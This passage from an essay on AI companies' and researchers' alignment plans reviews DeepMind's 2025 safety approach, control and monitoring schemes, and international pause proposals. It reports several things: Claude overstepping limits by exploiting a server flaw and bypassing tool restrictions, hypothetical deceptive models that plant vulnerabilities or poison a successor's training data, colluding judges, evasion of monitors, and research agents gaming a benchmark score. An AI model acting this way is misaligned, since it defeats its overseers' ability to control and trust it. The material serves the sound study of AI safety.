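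Anthropic nevertheless argued that its tests would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, examined how reliable that assessment was. It considered the assessment's reliability not yet critical, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That is a reason to accept the release, but it won't apply to the stronger models that Anthropic will have to assess with the same methods. A reader of the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 objected that the card was more reassuring than the evidence justified, partly because Anthropic had used very similar models as judges in the alignment assessment, which is another case of the shared-cause problem.

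In October Anthropic described more misbehaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the summer's incidents. All four are the sort of warning sign that Bowman wanted companies to trace to its cause in training.

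According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that month METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, questioned the methods of the August risk report but agreed that the risk was low. This outside opinion was a modest version of what Bowman had asked for in 2024, although METR could not overrule the company.

HuffPost Greece reported that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next generation of models in January 2027 instead of that month. Anthropic first wanted to improve its alignment standards and the protection of its model weights, and it moved dozens of employees from building models to security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei called the delay a precaution, said that no incident or well-founded concern had caused it, and added that Anthropic might extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress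 by January. The delay went beyond what *Core views* had committed the company to do, but Anthropic still decides whether its progress is satisfactory.

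## Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety

DeepMind's alignment team began publishing its views before MIRI asked the company for a plan in December 2022. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), a collection that team member Victoria Krakovna posted under the name Vika, brings together the team's opinions on *AGI Ruin*, its account of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and two essays on the sharp left turn. In 2023 the team shared slides on its strategy, warning that they were not a complete plan and that DeepMind had not officially endorsed them. This fits Soares's guess that people inside the company had plans the organisation had not agreed on.

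The team expected AGI to be a larger version of existing language models, fine-tuned with RLHF, and worried about two training failures. In specification gaming, the system learns to do the wrong thing because developers reward it. Goal misgeneralisation is roughly the same as inner misalignment. Together these could produce a system that seeks power and hides that it is doing so. The team agreed with Yudkowsky that abilities might generalise further than alignment, and that capable systems do not naturally accept correction. But it rejected the pivotal act, as in the 2022 survey, and thought interpretability was probably very hard but possible.

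The team hoped that its methods would not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because developers would apply them during training, while the model could still turn out aligned or misaligned. Developers could also restart the training, choose the data, and examine and change the model's goals. One commenter thought this improved the odds only slightly, since one misaligned superintelligence would be enough to lose and one aligned superintelligence that ended the danger would be enough to win. Another reader liked the plan but said that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like a problem than a piece of research.

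### What the 2025 paper aims at

On 2 April 2025 Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) announced a much fuller document in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, on the company's website. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is over 100 pages long and has thirty authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They call it a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". As well as listing problems, it puts the work in order and states the assumptions behind that order.

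Google DeepMind aims to build AGI without severe harm, which it defines as harm significant to humanity as a whole. For most technologies, it would release a product in stages and fix what goes wrong. It rejects this approach for severe harm, citing the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that alignment must work on the first critical try. But precautions against systems nobody has built rest on little evidence and may turn out useless or harmful, so DeepMind works on dangers from abilities it can foresee and defers the rest.

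The approach targets a foreseeable level of capability called "Exceptional AGI", a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Daniel Filan, who interviewed co-author Samuel Albanie in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), objected that anyone can beat 99% of people at an obscure language by learning ten words of it. Albanie answered that the comparison includes only people who already have the skill.

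One of the deferred dangers is goal drift, in which a model that learns and reasons at length during use changes its concepts and, with them, its goals. Shah and colleagues thought models were still too poor at learning during use for this to be urgent. They cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and said developers should keep monitoring this ability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on the original puzzles, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The puzzles measure only part of the ability, but this result should make the company reconsider the deferral.

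### Five assumptions

No other company plan states its assumptions as carefully. Shah and colleagues give the evidence for each assumption and explain how it shapes their choice of methods. Albanie told Filan that writing the assumptions down had made the researchers ask when they would have to abandon some of them. Bensinger had predicted this benefit. The last column of the table partly extends the paper's reasoning.

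| Assumption | What they conclude from it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep using current methods, learning and search with growing computing power | Build safety methods around training and reward | If progress stalls, the danger shrinks; if a different approach takes over, much of the plan stops applying |
| AI does not stop improving at human level | People need AI help to supervise it | Unaided people could supervise AI for longer |
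| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and 2030 is plausible | Prefer methods that developers can add to today's training at short notice | Slower, more fundamental research would have deserved more of the effort |
| AI may speed up AI research | Use AI to speed up safety research too | People have more time to react |
| Abilities grow without large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort | Test methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few | Methods meet abilities on which nobody has tested them |

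The first assumption is loose. Albanie said that it would still hold if developers abandoned transformers, the design behind current language models, but not if they built AI by copying human brains into computers. A loose assumption is more likely to be true, but Filan pointed out that it justifies fewer specific lines of research.

### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues group risks by their causes, because different causes need different remedies:

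- Misuse: a person tells an AI system to do harm, such as attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows to be wrong.
- Mistakes: the system does harm without realising it, as when it overloads a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, without any one of them being at fault. People might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control.

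The paper discusses only misuse and misalignment in depth. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, can handle most mistakes, because no adversary is trying to defeat it. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

To prevent misuse, the company tests models for dangerous abilities. If it finds any, it restricts access, protects the weights from theft, and has a separate team try to break the safeguards. A danger can also fall into more than one risk category, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help steal its weights. When Filan asked about one AI system seeking dangerous information from another, Albanie replied that the paper covers neither such requests nor harm that builds up piecemeal across several developers' systems.

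The remedies for misalignment and misuse can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want harm. They think alignment need not have this effect in principle, and they recommend robustness, limits on what AI can do, and above all good governance. DeepMind's safeguards against misuse cover some of this, but only for its own models.

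### How the company would train an aligned model

Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive misalignment. In their example, developers reward a programming model for each code change that human reviewers accept, and the model learns to pursue accepted changes instead of good code. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it and give it more access, it plants a vulnerability that lets it approve its own changes.

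Google DeepMind thinks that training is likely to reward some misaligned goal and that models are very likely to learn to plan. It is least sure whether models would develop undesirable long-term goals, which it rates between very unlikely and plausible. It had not yet observed such goals. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised DeepMind's honesty about misalignment and was perplexed that such statements from AI companies did not draw more attention.

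Shah and colleagues' remedy for misalignment starts from the principle that overseers could rule it out if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an answer and always judged the answer correctly. ARC's vault example shows how hard this is in the worst case. Shah and colleagues accept that, but they expect overseers to succeed with systems moderately more capable than themselves.

#### Amplified oversight

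Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight." The goal is for a person to judge each answer as well as they would if they understood all the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to think. As in OpenAI's approach, other models would help by pointing out flaws.

DeepMind relies mainly on debate, which works only if a lie is easier to expose than to defend. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into a hundred smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only guess which claim to challenge, with a 1% chance of being right. Nobody had solved this problem by 2025. A dishonest debater can also give different answers in different branches of the argument. The honest debater can expose this by erasing its opponent's memory of the debate and asking the question again, so that any contradiction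 shows.

The experiments that Shah and colleagues review gave mixed results. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly improve on asking a weak AI judge the question directly. In another experiment, training models by having them debate themselves raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. They attribute these results partly to the difficulty of simulating the gap between people and superhuman AI. Because of that difficulty, better results would not have settled whether debate works with superhuman AI.

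#### From expensive judgements to general good behaviour

Full oversight takes too many resources to use on every answer, so developers train models to approximate it with fewer resources, as they do with reward models in RLHF. They also want more information from each judgement, since a rater who picks the better of two answers provides at most one bit, while a written criticism can explain what went wrong.

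That still leaves situations the training did not cover. Shah and colleagues propose robust training, which involves searching for inputs that make the model misbehave, adding them to its training, and continuing to train it after release. AI judges, using fewer resources than full oversight, would check far more cases than people could. The judges therefore have to detect cases they cannot assess reliably and refer them for full oversight.

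Suppose a model gives a million answers and the judge is confident about 99% of them. People and debating models then examine the remaining 10,000. This works if the bad answers are among those 10,000, but a capable model may learn which answers the judge confidently approves and hide bad behaviour in them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates are less reliable when models try to fool the judge.

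The judge may also be misaligned and let bad behaviour through on purpose. Developers can test for this by slightly altering real data to create failures and checking whether the judge reports them. To protect another model, the judge would have to miss a given kind of failure almost every time, because reporting even half the cases would probably be enough to train the behaviour away. The test fails if the judge and the other model can recognise some feature that the planted examples lack.

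Interpretability is supposed to show whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, and whether its explanations match its actual reasoning. In 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that it could not yet do this. Filan asked why Google DeepMind didn't give up on it. Albanie replied that more effort might still achieve something, that success would be very valuable, and that some of his colleagues had clear ideas for progress.

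### What the safety case would rest on

All this work is meant to support a safety case. Shah and colleagues describe four possible arguments, which resemble the four that Clymer and colleagues had distinguished. The simplest is that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought this argument suited the models of 2025 but might soon stop applying. Another is that people would notice harmful actions in time to prevent the harm. The company also relies on measures that limit what a misaligned model could do. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that arguments based on these measures would probably be the main support for Gemini's safety case in the medium term, at least for misalignment and use inside the company.

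A third argument is that training gave the system the intended goal. A developer would have to show that the training covered enough of the situations the system will meet, and it is unclear how anyone could. The last argument is that researchers understand the finished model well enough to certify it without checking every input, and Shah and colleagues say they are far from that. Both arguments that an Exceptional AGI is actually aligned therefore depended on unsolved research.

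In June 2026 the company developed the fallback further by publishing a 35-page roadmap for preventing harm if alignment fails. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the company acknowledges in the roadmap that alignment may never be fully solved.

### If progress is not continuous

The continuity assumption matters most because it justifies every deferral. If abilities grow smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, the company can watch trends, test its safeguards on each generation, and leave superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues write that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, some major problem would very probably take them by surprise.

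The paper gives several kinds of evidence against sudden jumps in AI capability. Sudden leaps are rare in the history of other technologies. Researchers have predicted models' scores on broad benchmarks from the scores of models trained with a tenth of the computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks jump more often, but almost never from the level of guessing to above 90% in one step. The two clearest exceptions in the paper each came with roughly ten times as much training compute, an increase developers seldom make at once.

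This is good evidence against a leap from chatbot to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against sudden jumps in particular dangerous abilities, because smooth improvement in each step of a task can produce sudden improvement in the whole. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a fifty-step plan about 8% of the time. At 99%, it completes the plan about 61% of the time. Choosing a smoother measure can make an apparent jump disappear, but Shah and colleagues note that people often care about the measure that jumped, and that researchers may find the smooth one only afterwards.

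Google DeepMind also mentions that someone outside the company might discover a way of prompting a released model that greatly increases its abilities, suddenly giving many users abilities that had not passed safety tests. Its best safeguard against missed abilities is gradual release, since users together will probably discover what the company overlooked. But gradual release is a poor way to learn about an ability that does severe harm the first time somebody uses it.

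If progress jumped, the company would lose most of its reasons for deferral. It could no longer assume that it had tested its safeguards on a similar system, and the trusted older model would be much weaker than the new model it was used to evaluate. Shah and colleagues say that developers could respond to an occasional surprise with a crash effort, but that if progress became unpredictable enough, adequate protection would take too many resources.

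Even perfectly smooth progress would not rule out a sudden change in behavior, because the continuity assumption concerns what a system can do, not what it chooses to do. An accountant whose access grows slightly every month may steal nothing until she can empty the account and leave the country. Shah and colleagues describe how an AI model could similarly behave well until it sees compelling evidence that it is no longer in training. Shah later said that people would see problems coming, but made an exception for a model's inclination to misbehave. The plan relies on robust training and interpretability to address this danger, not on continuity.

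### Smooth progress in very little time

The assumption also does not limit how fast progress happens by the calendar. Shah and colleagues consider this with a model from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate keeps rising if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

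For chess programs, which have the best data, researchers estimated λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests slowing growth. For several other kinds of software the median estimate was above 1, but not significantly so. The model probably overstates growth by ignoring the chips needed for experiments, and understates it by assuming that nobody builds more chips. Shah and colleagues conclude only that accelerating growth is plausible.

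Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months. Each later doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, so the next four take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. A safety team that needs three months to test and repair its safeguards after each doubling falls behind in less than three years. Progress would still count as continuous, because each doubling comes from a proportionate increase in research effort.

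Filan put this objection to Albanie, imagining milestones that arrived every three days and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that at that pace AI systems would have to do much of the safety work, and called this "a fairly foundational component". The paper presents automated safety research as a way to speed up the work, not as its main aim as in OpenAI's approach. Albanie said the company has a more varied portfolio for now and would concentrate on automation if progress accelerated.

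Each generation of AI would then help to align the next. Shah and colleagues admit that this works only if the earlier system is aligned, since a misaligned one could sabotage research that people find hard to check. Albanie said that if the company could not become confident enough in its safeguards, progress would have to stop. He is right, but the paper contains no rule for stopping. Shah is less worried about speed, and told Wiblin that the first automated researchers would probably be expensive and inefficient, and that the acceleration would take years, not months.

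### Six tests

The approach passes the first two tests, the second more clearly than any earlier company plan. Shah and colleagues discuss five of the six main difficulties but don't claim to have solved them, and they leave out the sixth, other developers, so the approach fails the third test.

On the fourth test, the approach does fairly well at noticing failure. The company would have red teams try to show that an assumption in the alignment plan is false, something Yudkowsky complained that organisations didn't do. The approach is weaker on what would happen next. If developers abandoned current methods, the company would "fundamentally reconsider" its approach, but the paper does not say whether the company would keep training models in the meantime.

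On the sixth test, nothing in the paper binds the company to its plan, and Shah's interview raises doubts about whether it could follow one. He said that his team mostly knew what to do, and that getting it into Gemini was harder. A model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage others. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic instead of hostile, since they care about safety but can make only a few changes for it at a time. This is in tension with the idea of choosing methods that developers can apply at short notice. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem.

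The paper is weakest on the fifth test, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They chose methods that fit into existing training, so Google DeepMind could probably use them without falling far behind. But they write that governance is at least as important as the technical work, and that one developer's restraint may achieve little if another races ahead. If only some companies guard against misuse, an attacker can use another company's model. They hope the paper will help the industry agree on common standards, but don't explain how companies would reach such an agreement or how it would restrain a company that refused to join.

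Shah told Wiblin that governance might also fall behind as AI speeds up research. He expects alignment research to keep pace if companies give it enough computing power, because it resembles the research that makes models more capable. Governance needs different skills, and he doubts that people who work on it will want to use AI to go faster. He said that speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers.

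## Plans written by independent researchers

The plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are vague about other developers. Researchers outside the companies can be more frank, for example by discussing what a company should do when a rival is three months behind, or by arguing that nobody should build the next system at all. These researchers' plans differ most in how much time they think anyone will have.

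### Three months of delay

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, imagines an AI company that tells him it will build AGI by 2027 and promises to carry out his plan if it causes a delay of no more than three months. His own median date for an AI that could replace a top researcher at such a company was 2027. He argues that people who expect AGI later should still put the chance of a schedule like his above 10%, and that this is enough to need a plan.

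He deliberately assumes bad conditions. Nobody will stop racing, governments will sign no major treaties, and interpretability and scalable oversight will improve without a breakthrough. He then sets two minimum goals:

- By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company protects its model weights at SL4, the second-highest level on a five-level security scale. A thief who copied the model would have no reason to keep its safeguards.
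- The first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must not be scheming successfully. Scheming is a newer word for roughly what this field called deceptive alignment.

If the company met both goals, it could use the AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and use the results to align the next system.

How the company guards against scheming depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. If people can read it and it reflects the model's real reasons, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on monitoring. Small, fast models would check the large model's reasoning and actions, and lightweight detectors would check its internal computations. If the reasoning became unreadable, he would rely mainly on control, in which developers assume the model is scheming and arrange its work so that it can be useful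 without doing serious harm. In either case, the other method would be the second line of defence. He thinks readable reasoning is worth up to twice the cost in ordinary uses and five times the cost in high-stakes ones.

He also says what should change the plan. If heavy reinforcement learning led a model to develop its own language, he would want the company to disclose this immediately and put significant effort into decoding it. He wants a company's leaders to agree beforehand on what evidence would make them pause, and then to look for it, but he doesn't suggest what that evidence should be.

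Hobbhahn lists many of the plan's faults himself. He calls it an attempt to throw everything at the problem, with no stated limit on acceptable risk and no evidence that its defences would fail independently. He also notes that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might refuse to accept the trade-offs of readable reasoning. The plan's security goal was also far off. One commenter inferred from Google's safety framework that the company's security was then below SL3, though a former employee thought highly of it.

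In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader accepted that governments might not react in time, but pointed out that assuming so leaves out any work that might make them react, such as demonstrating dangerous abilities to officials. Another wrote that monitoring helps only if the company stops using a model it catches scheming, and that Hobbhahn says little about how to train an aligned model. The same reader asked what would happen once others stole or reproduced the first aligned AGI. This is the most serious gap, because Hobbhahn assumes that nobody will stop racing.

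A third reader thought he was too gloomy. Taken literally, his text implies that a company with readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely cause a catastrophe if all it lacked was control as a second defence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the emphasis on early AGI more generally. It argues that people choosing where to work should consider both how likely each AGI date is and how much their work would achieve if that date were right.

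### Spending a lead

Ryan Greenblatt sorts plans by how much political will and lead time exist. His Plan A requires enough will for an international agreement, while Plan D is for a safety team that can't stop its company from training stronger systems. In Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and is willing to spend some of that lead on safety. He and Thomas Larsen wrote a detailed roadmap for Plan C, which they call a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary by another writer, makes the roadmap's rules easier to follow.

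The company first prepares its safety methods while its models are too weak to be a serious danger. Once AI makes its researchers' labour about three times as productive, scheming becomes a serious concern, so the company controls its models closely while using them for as much safety research as it can. It keeps making them more capable until they reach Min-H, the roadmap's term for the lowest level of general ability at which AI systems could run AI development and safety research without people, if they were also aligned.

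Then the company pauses and uses most of its lead to make these systems trustworthy. After that it hands over to them, and they develop their own successors and make the strategic decisions.

Greenblatt and Larsen would pause late because AI labour is worth more later. Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up less than AI research in general, and one of his estimates puts the safety speed-up at the general speed-up raised to the power of 0.6. On that estimate, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast when AI makes AI researchers' labour three times as productive, and about five times as fast when it makes their labour fifteen times as productive. A four-month pause would therefore yield less than eight months of safety research at the earlier point and about twenty at the later one.

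The argument for waiting depends on the company being able to control its models in the meantime. If it can't, or if it has an unusually long lead, it might pause earlier. When security is poor, an early slowdown can sacrifice little of the company's lead, because a rival that progresses mainly by stealing its models and methods will slow down too. The company should continue beyond Min-H if it can still control stronger models and they would speed up the safety work, though Greenblatt and Larsen expect people's understanding to be the bottleneck by then.

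After the handover, the AIs still have to deal with the leading company's rivals. They might give away an alignment method that adds little overhead, outrace everyone, or help get competitors regulated. The roadmap's remaining option is sabotage, which could go as far as the leading company taking over the world. This is close to Yudkowsky's pivotal act, except that the company would have handed the decision to its AI.

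Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, and they expect real companies to behave less reasonably than the company in it. The plan depends heavily on judging when to hand over to the AIs. The company would test whether its AIs do hard, uncheckable work well and honestly, but those tests are informative only if the AIs aren't scheming. To rule out scheming, the company would mostly study models that it had caught scheming or had deliberately made to scheme, and a natural schemer might be different.

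The plan also needs leaders who will use up their lead when the time comes. 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, wrote in its notes to an episode recorded in October 2025 that no company had said what fraction of its AI labour it would move to safety. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider "self-immolation", in which a company stops, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them its safety research. They think this might one day look like the obviously right choice, but that chief executives would almost certainly refuse.

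### A deal between rivals

Larsen is also part of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story of Plan A in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries act in their own interests. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

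Under the plan, the United States and China first take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and by finding the huge data centres that hold most of them. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country then moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other can inspect.

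Companies continue to train stronger models there, but both countries limit how capable the models can be and raise the limit at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them for alignment research until the countries are confident enough to give fully aligned AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons.

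80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists rules for when things go wrong. Frontier data centres publish their training and alignment methods so outsiders can spot dangerous practices. If the deal collapses, each side can use kill switches to destroy the chips the other gained under it. If alignment remains unsolved, the countries can extend the pause indefinitely.

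However, Alexander also explains that they can't wait very long, because he expects the agreement to break down eventually, as the New START arms treaty did. Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The missing 1.5% of chips also limits the wait, since the group calculates that a country secretly using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. An indefinite pause is therefore a good rule for an agreement that may last only a decade or two, but it doesn't protect anyone if alignment takes fifty years.

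A reader of the announcement objected that limits on data centres might not be enough, because researchers could discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such discoveries. One reply was that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Another was that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Someone else asked what would happen if both governments knew the method and could each run it in secret. The first reader admitted that this would still be very bad.

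In a reply under *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, someone from the project acknowledged that it may be very hard to make AIs competent at philosophical questions, and that the group should have thought about this more carefully. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best published blueprint, but says its weakest point is people's conduct, which chip inspections can't check. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time.

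### Stopping until it is safe

In December 2022 MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment. Three years later its governance researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a plan that doesn't depend on solving alignment soon. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current, safe AI. These restrictions would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

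The ban on research makes this plan stricter than Plan A, and it answers the objection about efficient methods more directly. Scher and colleagues make verification central because the parties won't trust one another. But verification would be harder in one respect than under Plan A, where a hidden project would lag far behind the legal data centres. If everyone else had stopped, a hidden project of the same size might lead the world.

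The AI Futures Project includes a long halt, which it calls Plan S, as an alternative that might even be better than its own plan. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, supporters of the halt disagreed with the group about what people would do with the extra decades. One suspected that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use the time to increase human intelligence. A member of the project replied that raising the whole world's intelligence so dramatically was almost impossible within thirty years and very unlikely within sixty.

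The proposal's main weakness is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In 2026 the heads of some AI companies also called for more time, but that falls far short of agreeing to stop. The proposal does well on the part of the fifth test that most company plans fail, because it explains how to restrain other developers. But it gives a single company very little to do until governments act.

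### Proof instead of trust

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by researchers from Berkeley, MIT and other institutions, focuses less on time than on what should count as evidence. It argues that AI systems will soon matter as much to public safety as critical infrastructure does, so their developers should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, a developer would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that its system is safe.

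The approach uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose a company wants an AI to operate the gates of a dam. The company writes a world model, which is a mathematical description of how rainfall and gate settings change the water level. It also writes a safety specification, which might require the level to stay below the top of the dam and the outflow never to flood the town downstream. A verifier then checks whether the AI's decisions satisfy the specification in every situation the world model allows, and the AI operates the gates only if they do.

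A verifier is appealing for the same reason as Leike's theorem prover. A deceptive AI gains nothing by behaving well during tests, because the company doesn't rely on them. The authors think it could be feasible to build systems with such guarantees that still compete with systems that have none.

The world model is hard to build. Engineers can describe a reservoir accurately, but an AI that writes software or advises a government affects the world through people, and nobody has equations for how a minister will respond to advice. The specification is just as hard, because it would need a mathematical definition of "harm". A proof also covers only what the world model includes. Suppose a proof limits the risk of catastrophe to 0.1% if the world model is accurate. If there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, and a 20% chance of catastrophe when it does, the total risk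 is about 1.1%, eleven times the proven limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possible omission.

Like Wentworth's *The Plan*, this approach to general AI depends on discoveries nobody has made. It could still work for narrow systems such as the dam, and it could be the long-term goal of plans that buy time. Under Plan A, for example, millions of AI researchers would eventually try to develop systems that people could prove safe.

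### Six months ahead, with a deceptive model

Researchers have planned around leads of six months to two years for some time. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* describes an imaginary company, Magma, which has that long to take special precautions before a rival is likely to deploy comparable AI.

Suppose a company is six months ahead, and its best model writes much of the code for training the next one. A monitor flags a passage in the model's reasoning. The model has decided to plant examples in the training data that would pass its hidden goals on to its successor, and has noted that the reviewers are unlikely to notice.

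| Plan | What happens to the model | What happens to the six months |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's plan | The company follows a response it prepared earlier: carry on, retrain or discard | It spends at most three of them |
| Plan C | The company reconsiders every use of the model, tightens control and studies what happened | It spends most of them, sooner if control is failing |
| Plan A | The model stays in a guarded data centre, and the countries have reason not to raise the ceiling | The lead matters little, because both countries move together |
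| MIRI's halt | The company would not have trained a model this dangerous | Nobody is racing |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The company can't deploy the model without strong evidence that it is safe | Six months is probably too short to produce the evidence |

Hobbhahn wanted companies to decide in advance when to do nothing, when to retrain a model and when to discard it, but he didn't give criteria for these decisions. He warned that punishing a model for scheming might only teach it to hide better. If a monitor had been catching nine in ten attempts, and the company trained the model until the alarms stopped, the company couldn't tell whether the model had stopped scheming or now schemed only in ways the monitor missed.

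Greenblatt and Larsen give the most complete instructions. They say the company should tell the public and keep records that outsiders can verify, because rivals may suspect that it staged the incident. It should try to stop its AIs from learning that it has caught one of them, and test how they would behave if they knew. It should improve its safeguards whether or not it plans to continue. They are generally wary of training directly against the behaviour, although they would consider it if the company were desperate or had many other ways to detect scheming.

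The discovery wouldn't automatically start the pause, though the pause is due anyway if the model has reached Min-H. The company might then spend five months on safety research, which at five times the normal speed is about 25 months of work, and keep one month in reserve for the AIs after the handover. But the company has just caught its main source of labour trying to corrupt the next model, so people would need to check much of that research, and the speed-up would shrink. If the model is weaker and the company can still control it, Greenblatt and Larsen would probably continue.

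That advice will look reckless to anyone who thinks alignment is very hard. The MIRI researchers think building superintelligence soon would probably cause extinction, so they see little value in a few months of research by AIs that may be untrustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen think that once people have powerful AI, they can probably use repeated experiments to learn how to prevent scheming, and they doubt that governments will provide a better option. Hobbhahn makes the same assumption about governments, but a commenter under his post gave examples of governments changing quickly, such as the passage of the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

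A company can use more than one plan, however. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends combining measures that depend on different conditions. Hobbhahn's monitoring would help a Plan C company, and if that company caught a model misbehaving, Greenblatt and Larsen would have it use the incident to argue for Plan A. They warn that the government might not be convinced, and that the company might have to keep using models it has repeatedly caught misbehaving.

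Even a convinced government would need time, because the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to develop, by Alexander's estimate. A company with a six-month lead could use the incident to get an agreement only if somebody had started building that technology long before.

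## Can AI systems do the alignment research the plans assign to them?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and most of the independent planners expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research that people won't have time for. In 2022 nobody could test this, because no model could run a research project. By 2026 models could work alone for days, and several teams had measured the results. The models did very well when a computer could score each attempt, but experts rejected their work on open questions.

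### Problems with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and their best method recovered 97%. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

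The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they partly fitted their methods to the test. They also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Their best method also worked on maths and coding tasks, but another promising one failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspected they had applied it badly.

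In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went from one problem to ten, choosing kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, and wrote down the method before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score.

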